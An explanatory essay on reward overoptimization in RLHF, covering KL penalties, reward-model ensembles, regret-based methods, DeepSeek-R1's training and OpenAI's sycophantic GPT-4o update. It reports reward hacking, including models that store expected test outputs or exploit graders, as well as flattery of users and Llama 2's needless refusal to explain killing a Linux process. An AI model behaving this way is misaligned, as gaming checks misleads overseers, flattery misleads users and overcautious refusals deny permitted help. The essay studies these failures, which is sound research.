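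The reason seems to be where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the current policy writes, while imitation pulls the model toward answers from another source, which it may rarely write itself. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate only its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it changed. This training behaved like full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both good and bad answers written by other models behaved like ordinary imitation.

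In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared penalties of β = 0.05 and β = 0 on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The balance between skills gained and skills lost was about the same with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Imitation training also caused less loss of existing skills when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Lambert presents the two studies as complementary accounts of why reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than imitation does.

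These results undermine the claim that a policy stays close to its starting point because of the KL penalty. But both studies used rewards that only marked an answer right or wrong. Once a policy always answers correctly, every answer earns the same reward, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to change. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The nearest policy that is always correct makes each correct answer five times as likely and drops the rest, which gives a KL divergence from the original of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest successful policy.

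A learned reward model has no such stopping point, because one correct answer can always score a little higher than another. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a small chat model against a learned reward without a KL penalty. The gold reward peaked 27 nats from the starting model with PPO and 39 nats with GRPO, a variant that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Learning from its own samples therefore slows a policy's drift but doesn't keep the policy within the 10 nats or so that OpenAI reported for early summarization models.

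Those distances also complicate the weak-optimization account. If quality always fell soon after a policy left its starting point, a peak at 39 nats would be unlikely. But the judge was another reward model, and some of the distance may have come from changes that affected neither score.

### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also make the reward more conservative by using an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately for the same job. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied this approach, using a larger reward model to evaluate the results. The policy can maximize the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

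If one member gives the showy answer about bread 4 points and four others give it −1, the average is 0 and the lowest score is −1, so either rule removes the incentive to write it. If all five members learned from the same labelers that citations are a good sign, they may all give it 4. Then the average and the lowest score are both 4, and there is no disagreement to penalize.

Suppose each reward model in an ensemble has an error variance of 1, half from mistakes that all the models share and half from mistakes of its own. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in practice and concluded, in their paper's title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

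Caution can also reduce quality. Wang and colleagues compared several methods by the highest gold reward each reached, measured as an improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs.

| Reward used in training | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| One reward model, GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
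| Average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case score | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Both ensembles peaked lower than plain PPO, though after somewhat more optimization. Ensembles could still reduce overoptimization, because a method can lower the peak and also make the fall after it less steep. But a developer who can find the peak and stop there would have done better with the single reward model.

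### Planning for the worst case

The last two rows of the table come from methods that assume the reward model could be wrong by a certain total amount on each prompt. One maximizes the score the policy would get if the errors were as damaging as possible. Wang and colleagues' method minimizes *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same set of errors.

In the bread example, the reward model gives the vague, useful and showy answers 0, 1 and 4 points respectively. Suppose the developer allows for a total error of 4 points, and neither method uses a reference model. To protect the worst-case score, the best policy divides its answers evenly between useful and showy, so that no single error can lower the score too much. To limit regret, the best policy gives the showy answer 87.5% of the time and the useful one 12.5%, because avoiding the top-scoring answer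 would lose many points if the reward model turned out to be right.

Extra caution helps in this example. The policy that protects the worst-case score has an average true worth of 0, while the one that limits regret has −0.75. Wang and colleagues prove that limiting regret is at least as good when the reward model ranks the answers correctly, which it doesn't do in this example. In their experiment, the reward model agreed with the judge on 85.7% of pairs, so its ranking was usually right and extra caution mostly meant less improvement.

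Limiting regret raised the peak score by 13% compared with GRPO, but the peak came about 6 nats closer to the starting model. The method therefore produced more improvement per nat, but did not let the model move further before its score peaked. It also did not prevent a decline, since the researchers note that all the methods can deteriorate after the model drifts too far. They used the judge's scores to choose the initial allowance for error and other settings, and a developer without a gold reward would not have those scores.

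Wang and colleagues call KL regularization a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not fix the proxy. That seems right, and it fits the math experiment in which the penalty mattered only with the flawed judge. But the best version of their own method still relies on distance from the reference model. It allows for more error as KL divergence grows, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable farther from the reference model.

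Other methods combine caution with a restraint. Huang, Block and colleagues' version of best-of-n, which stops extra samples from doing harm, is pessimistic in this sense because its chi-squared penalty guards against overrated answers. In *GARDO*, a method for image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the KL penalty only to the images whose rank under the training reward is most inflated compared with their average rank under two other reward models. They report that penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. If the same holds for text, an ordinary KL penalty mostly penalizes answers that the reward model judges well enough. The selective version depends on the reward models making different mistakes, as an ensemble does.

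### Accuracy among the best answers

A more accurate reward model should permit more optimization, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that overoptimization comes mainly from the reward model's errors in scoring the best answers.

In their model, the quality of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers that it beats, so the reference model averages 50%. The reward model gives the same range of scores as a perfect one but may put some answers in the wrong order. Because the range of scores doesn't change, the KL divergence depends only on β. Their formula gives the following average quality for four reward models.

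| Reward model | 0.6 nats | 2 nats | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Reverses the order within the best tenth | 79% | 92% | 90% |
| Reverses the order within the best half | 63% | 55% | 50% |
| Reverses the order within the worst nine-tenths | 48% | 84% | 100% |

A reward model that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly is useless at 0.6 nats but nearly perfect under strong optimization. One that ranks the best half in reverse order produces the familiar rise and fall in true reward, with a peak near 0.6 nats. The argument therefore applies mainly to strong optimization. A developer who optimizes weakly needs a reward model that ranks ordinary answers correctly, and ordinary preference data provides the information to train one.

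The table also shows that confusing excellent answers with very good ones can't do much damage by itself. Reversing the order of the best tenth of answers still leaves the policy at the 90th percentile. Quality collapses only if the reward model ranks bad answers at the top, as it did with the showy answer. If it gave its highest scores to the worst 1% of answers, strong optimization would bring average quality close to zero.

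To score the strongest answers more accurately, the researchers used a separate rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model checked which criteria an answer met. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and asked it to add or refine criteria to distinguish them. For one medical question, it added a criterion that the answer should mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

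They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these rewards, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. On medical questions, the win rate rose from 21.7% with the first rubrics to 34.4% after several rounds of refinement on varied, strong answers. On financial questions, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. One round of refinement with answers from a weaker model brought almost no improvement on the medical questions. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but scores also improved on benchmarks with criteria written by experts, so GPT-4.1's preferences can't explain all of the gains.

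In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually showed overoptimization too. The researchers tracked training steps instead of KL divergence, so it is unclear how much more divergence the refined rubrics allowed before the decline.

Judging strong answers more accurately plausibly helps produce a better policy, but the link is loose. Refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors, and from 66.2% to 69.8% on weaker answers. However, the rubrics with the highest agreement on strong answers, 49.2%, did not produce the best policy. Refining on more varied answers gave slightly lower agreement but a better policy, perhaps because it covered more of the ways an answer can go wrong.

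### Renewing the feedback

The fresh-feedback explanation predicts that collecting new comparisons between training rounds lets quality keep rising. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. The KL penalty was tiny, so the restraints could do little to stop the policy from exploiting a bad reward.

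Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, and the gold reward rose. But for most versions of the method the gains became small after the third round, and no version eliminated overoptimization by the end of the fourth. This pattern broadly matches Gao and colleagues' formula, which predicts that each additional round helps less, but these experiments don't test the amounts it predicts.

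Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives, presumably because the old comparisons keep the reward model from repeating mistakes that earlier rounds corrected. But the fourth reward model therefore had four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement may have come from the amount of data rather than its freshness. Bai and colleagues' test with crowdworkers is better evidence on whether freshness matters, because it held the total amount of data fixed.

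Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. New comparisons can train the reward model to score an unwanted behavior lower, but a policy that almost always produces that behavior may generate too few other answers for training to reinforce.

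This fits poorly with the idea that many short, safe steps can add up to a large change in the policy. In the reliable version, every round trains the policy from the same starting point with a better reward model. Its success therefore supports the accurate-reward explanation as much as the fresh-feedback one. When a policy does continue from round to round, the new comparisons have to arrive before it settles into an exploit, so developers who rely on fresh feedback may still need some restraint within each round.

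## How strongly deployed models have been optimized

Most of the experiments so far used models far smaller than the assistants people use. But the weak-optimization account also implies that the developers of those assistants stopped raising the reward model's score before its flaws did much damage. We can partly check this against the developers' own papers.

### Published training settings

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with several strengths of KL penalty and had people rate the results. Models did best with a coefficient β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly with 0 or 2. A small penalty therefore improved the ratings, as the weak-optimization account predicts. The test doesn't show whether stopping the unpenalized run sooner would have worked as well.

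InstructGPT's reward also deliberately differed from the goal it was tested against. Labelers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they compared answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. InstructGPT still beat GPT-3, so the mismatch did no obvious harm at that level of optimization.

Later developers published other settings. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes a family of open models from the Chinese company Baichuan. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned only from automatic checks of its answers.

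| Model or project | Reward | KL coefficient β | Extent of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model | 0.01 to 0.02 worked best | About 31,000 prompts |
| *Baichuan 2* | Reward model | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 350 iterations |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Reward model | 0.05, or 0.0325 with the largest reward models | One pass through the prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1, final stage | Reward models and answer checks | 0.001 | 1,700 steps, the last 400 with reward models |
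| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer checks | 0.001 | 10,400 steps |

The coefficients can't be compared directly, because each depends on the scale of the reward. The number of training steps or answers isn't a reliable measure of optimization strength either. One step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 answers. If the final stage of DeepSeek-R1 used batches of the same size, its last 400 steps used about 205,000 answers. A normal run by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 used two million, about ten times as many, but that doesn't mean their models were optimized ten times as hard.

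The reasons developers give for stopping are more useful. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested up to three passes through the prompts. Going beyond one brought no improvement, and training occasionally collapsed. This suggests that the normal stopping point is close to the peak, as the weak-optimization account predicts, although unstable training can also cause a collapse. The paper also offers some support for the accurate-reward explanation, because reducing the penalty helped with reward models of 70 billion parameters but not with smaller ones.

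*Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions of Meta's chat model, trained in successive rounds. Up to the fourth, Meta used only *rejection sampling*: drawing several answers from the current model, keeping those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning on them. It then added PPO. The paper plots the best reward among as many as 100 samples, and choosing the best of 100 moves the output at most 3.6 nats. But a series of such weak steps can amount to strong optimization. If four rounds each did this, starting from the previous round's model, some answers could become up to 100 million times as likely as they were at the start.

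Meta ran rejection sampling only on its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's selected answers. The smaller models gained some of the effects of optimization without being optimized against the reward model themselves in those rounds. Their distance from their starting points would therefore be a poor measure of how strongly Meta had optimized against the reward model.

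Developers can also limit optimization when they choose which saved version to release. In the 2026 lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert says the team behind Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, passed over versions that maximized scores on chat benchmarks judged by language models and released one that was better at math, code and reasoning.

Developers of closed assistants publish much less. OpenAI's most detailed account of a failed update, discussed below, describes the kinds of reward it used but gives no KL divergence, number of steps or weighting. Lambert writes in the *Over Optimization* chapter of his textbook that researchers follow KL divergence closely during training and treat a very large value as a possible sign of a bug. So laboratories probably have the figures that would show how far training has moved their assistants.

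### DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps on preference rewards

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case of a developer deliberately limiting optimization against a learned reward. The first of its two reinforcement learning stages focused on reasoning. The second lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues explain that more steps with those rewards may lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward to score highly without doing what people want.

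The developers worked on the reward itself as well as limiting the number of steps. They used two learned rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also made sure that winning and losing answers had similar lengths, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones.

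The KL penalty can't have restrained the model much. The second stage kept most of the first stage's settings, apparently including a β of 0.001. At that value, moving 100 nats from the reference model incurs a penalty of only about 0.1 reward points, though this is approximate because the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers. The developers were relying on early stopping to limit optimization.

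The evidence is a graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Over roughly 700 steps, the score from the helpfulness reward model trends upward while the policy solves fewer programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The drop is modest, since the accuracy axis spans only eight percentage points.

Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the graph has another possible explanation. It tracks coding ability, which the helpfulness reward wasn't meant to measure, and doesn't show whether answers to ordinary questions got worse. Training on general questions might erode coding skill even if the helpfulness reward were perfect, much as InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tasks. The graph is good evidence that long training on a preference reward does some harm, but weaker evidence that errors in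 the reward model caused it.

The brief optimization seems to have had a large effect. During the second stage, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks. The first stage, which focused on reasoning, had raised the AlpacaEval score by about 6 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by about 4, so the preference rewards probably produced most of the second-stage gains.

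Those numbers may overstate how much the method helped. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it judged the pairs for the reward model, so DeepSeek-R1 was in effect trained for the style of test later used to evaluate it. After an adjustment for style, the finished model also tied for first place in January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models' answers. But no one collected votes on the version from just before the preference rewards, so the votes don't measure how much those 400 steps contributed.

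### Longer training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 26 times as many steps as DeepSeek-R1 did with preference rewards. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

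It did have a KL penalty, but a nominal one. With β at 0.001, the exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies a correct answer's weight by e^1000 relative to a wrong one. The developers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Neither this kind of training nor the 2026 recipes that drop the penalty altogether have the restraint that the weak-optimization account describes.

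Learned reward models do not appear to withstand the same amount of optimization. Guo and colleagues did not use them for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take more computing and complicate the process. Using the same algorithm, DeepSeek trained for more than 10,000 steps with verifiable rewards but stopped using learned rewards after 400. This strongly suggests that the quality of the reward determines how much optimization is safe. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gave a similar reason, that reading preferences are subjective while math and code problems have verifiable answers.

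The developers also chose tasks that suited their checks. They left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. To build test cases for some of their programming problems, they had a model write candidate tests and kept those that accepted known correct programs and caught known faulty ones. Verifiable rewards are reliable partly because of this kind of work.

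A reward based on checks leaves out any quality the checks don't test. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became good at math, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval. Its reward did not include readability, and the models of omitted features would predict that readability would suffer. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward made coding performance slightly worse.

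#### When the checks themselves have flaws

Models can hack rewards computed by programs as well as rewards from reward models. Lambert describes this in current large-scale training on verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

The formula for the best policy suggests that cheating should be most common on problems the model rarely solves honestly. When every passing answer gets the same reward, training raises the probability of each by the same factor, so honest and dishonest passes keep their original proportions. Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and once in 10,000 attempts the starting model writes one that just stores the ten expected outputs. On an easy problem that the model initially solves honestly 20% of the time, about one pass in 2,000 will be a cheat after training. On a hard problem that it initially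 solves honestly once in ten million attempts, 99.9% of passes will be cheats.

A check used as a verifiable reward can look sound on ordinary problems but fail on the ones where developers most want progress. Reward models have the same weakness with unusual answers, but a flaw in a test is often easier to find and fix than a flaw in a neural network. The success of verifiable rewards shows that language models can withstand strong reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much optimization a reward model trained on human preferences can withstand.

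### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This explanation differs from overoptimization, in which a model is trained too far against a reward. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,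 said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI doesn't mention longer training or a weaker penalty in either account. We can't rule either out without the training figures, but a small example shows that neither is necessary. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the reference model flatters the user 10% of the time and otherwise answers honestly. The primary reward scores the honest answer 2 points higher, and the user-feedback reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. Training uses a weighted average of the two.

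| Weight on user feedback | Flattery at β = 1 | Flattery at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 45% |

With a weight of 25% or less, stronger optimization makes flattery rarer. Above 40%, the combined reward favors flattery, so stronger optimization makes it more common. A developer could raise the weight in several small steps and see little harm at each, until one more step made the combined reward favor flattery. This fits OpenAI's remark that the changes had looked beneficial individually.

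At β = 1, the policy trained only on the primary reward is 0.06 nats from the reference model, while the policy trained on the equal mixture is only about 0.015 nats away, even though it flatters ten times as often. A developer who used KL divergence to look for signs of trouble would therefore have been more concerned about the policy that flatters less.

Stronger optimization and a changed mix aren't entirely separate explanations, though. Adding a new reward means optimizing something that previously had no influence on training. Lambert thinks the user-feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards, and his intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. If that's right, the same mixture might have been tolerable in a shorter run. OpenAI's account neither confirms this nor rules it out.

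The episode is a poorly controlled experiment because several things changed at once. OpenAI published its explanation within about a week and called its view of the causes an early assessment. It has also seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, which can happen without any change in how a reward is optimized. Still, the company's planned remedies included changing the reward, by revising how it collects and uses feedback and giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and testing for sycophancy before launch.

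### What users liked

OpenAI had tried the update before launch on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

Approval held up in the measurements OpenAI had, unlike in the curve that Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. The failure came from the gap that worried davidad, between quick approval and considered judgment. Neither a KL penalty nor early stopping addresses that gap, and new feedback of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

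The launch decision was also a kind of optimization. OpenAI tests many adjustments, combines the promising ones, and then tests the result to decide whether to release it. Each choice favors models that users approve of, much as best-of-n favors answers that a reward model scores highly. No penalty limits this selection, and a training run's KL divergence doesn't measure it.

Meta provided a more extreme example in the same month. It advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but an experimental chat version had earned that ranking. According to Lambert, Meta had tuned that version for the site's voters, and it wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model placed far lower when voters later judged it. Although the votes were real human preferences collected on a large scale, a developer could optimize for them in a way that made the score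 a poor guide to the product.

An older complaint, that some models had received "too much RLHF", has a similar answer. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, saying that doing so would be harmful. Lambert argues that the training method is not to blame for such refusals. The developers had chosen data and guidelines that favored caution, and the way they deployed the models, including their standing instructions, also contributed. Weaker optimization might have produced fewer refusals, but rewarding sensible answers would also have done so, without sacrificing the benefits of training.

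Early chat models showed some signs of overoptimization. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", constant apologies, hedging, and in one case an answer that kept repeating the word "Javascript". Some of these behaviors reached users, so developers haven't always stopped optimizing before the reward's flaws became visible, though the products were still useful.

### How far assistants are from their base models

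Another way to judge the strength of optimization is by how much post-training (all the training after pretraining) has changed a model. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only picks a format and tone. If it's true, a little post-training should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and RLHF may never have needed strong optimization.

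Some comparisons fit this view. Lambert shows how three open models answered the same 16 prompts before and after preference tuning. Before tuning, they tend to write a single block of prose. Afterwards, they keep the same facts but put the definition first and add headings and numbered lists. Similarly, Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute bring it out.

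But Lambert rejects the dismissive view that post-training is "just style". A clearer style makes an answer more useful, and preference tuning can also improve skills. In Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, the preference stage raised the fine-tuned model's scores in math, coding and instruction following, and the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 report similarly broad gains. All three used DPO, but DPO doesn't always bring such gains. Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that it improved human preference and worsened benchmark results.

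Lambert's examples are good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, but they don't show that the models moved far from their base models, because ability can improve a lot over a small distance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement on AIME, from 15.6% to 77.9%, could in principle have required a distance of only 0.96 nats per answer, if the base model had been equally likely to solve every problem. The actual distance was almost certainly much larger, since the model also learned to write far longer answers. Even a purely cosmetic change can require a large distance. If a base model opens one answer in a thousand with a particular heading, a policy that always does so is at least 6.9 nats away.

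Comparing models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can mislead for a related reason. In a 500-token answer, a trained model might behave exactly like the base model at 95% of positions and, at the other 25, always pick a token to which the base model gave a 10% chance. The two models would be about 58 nats apart, even though most readers would call them nearly identical.

Differences in response length also make distances measured on older models hard to apply to new ones. OpenAI's early summarization models typically began to get worse at a distance of 10 nats, which is 0.25 nats per token for a 40-token summary. Over 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the same distance is 0.0025 nats per token, and hardly any useful training could keep the change that small. A modern assistant that has moved 100 nats may therefore have been optimized strongly, or it may just write long answers.

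### What the public record leaves out

The natural test of the weak-optimization account would be to retrain a deployed assistant with looser restraints and see whether people liked the result less. InstructGPT's 2022 trial of different penalties comes closest. For current assistants, the public has access to the finished product and sometimes a few training settings, but not to longer training runs for comparison.

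Failed runs are missing too, because a team that trained too hard, got a worse model and went back to an earlier version would normally publish only the settings that worked. This makes it hard to learn anything from how short published runs are. Developers tune their settings until further training stops helping, so they will tend to stop near the model's peak performance, whether it comes after 400 steps or 10,000. They may also stop because of cost, or because another stage of training would improve the model more for the same money.

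The GPT-4o update is documented only because it reached the public and OpenAI chose to explain it. An assistant that became slightly more persuasive and slightly less accurate with each update would attract much less attention, and users might rate it very highly.
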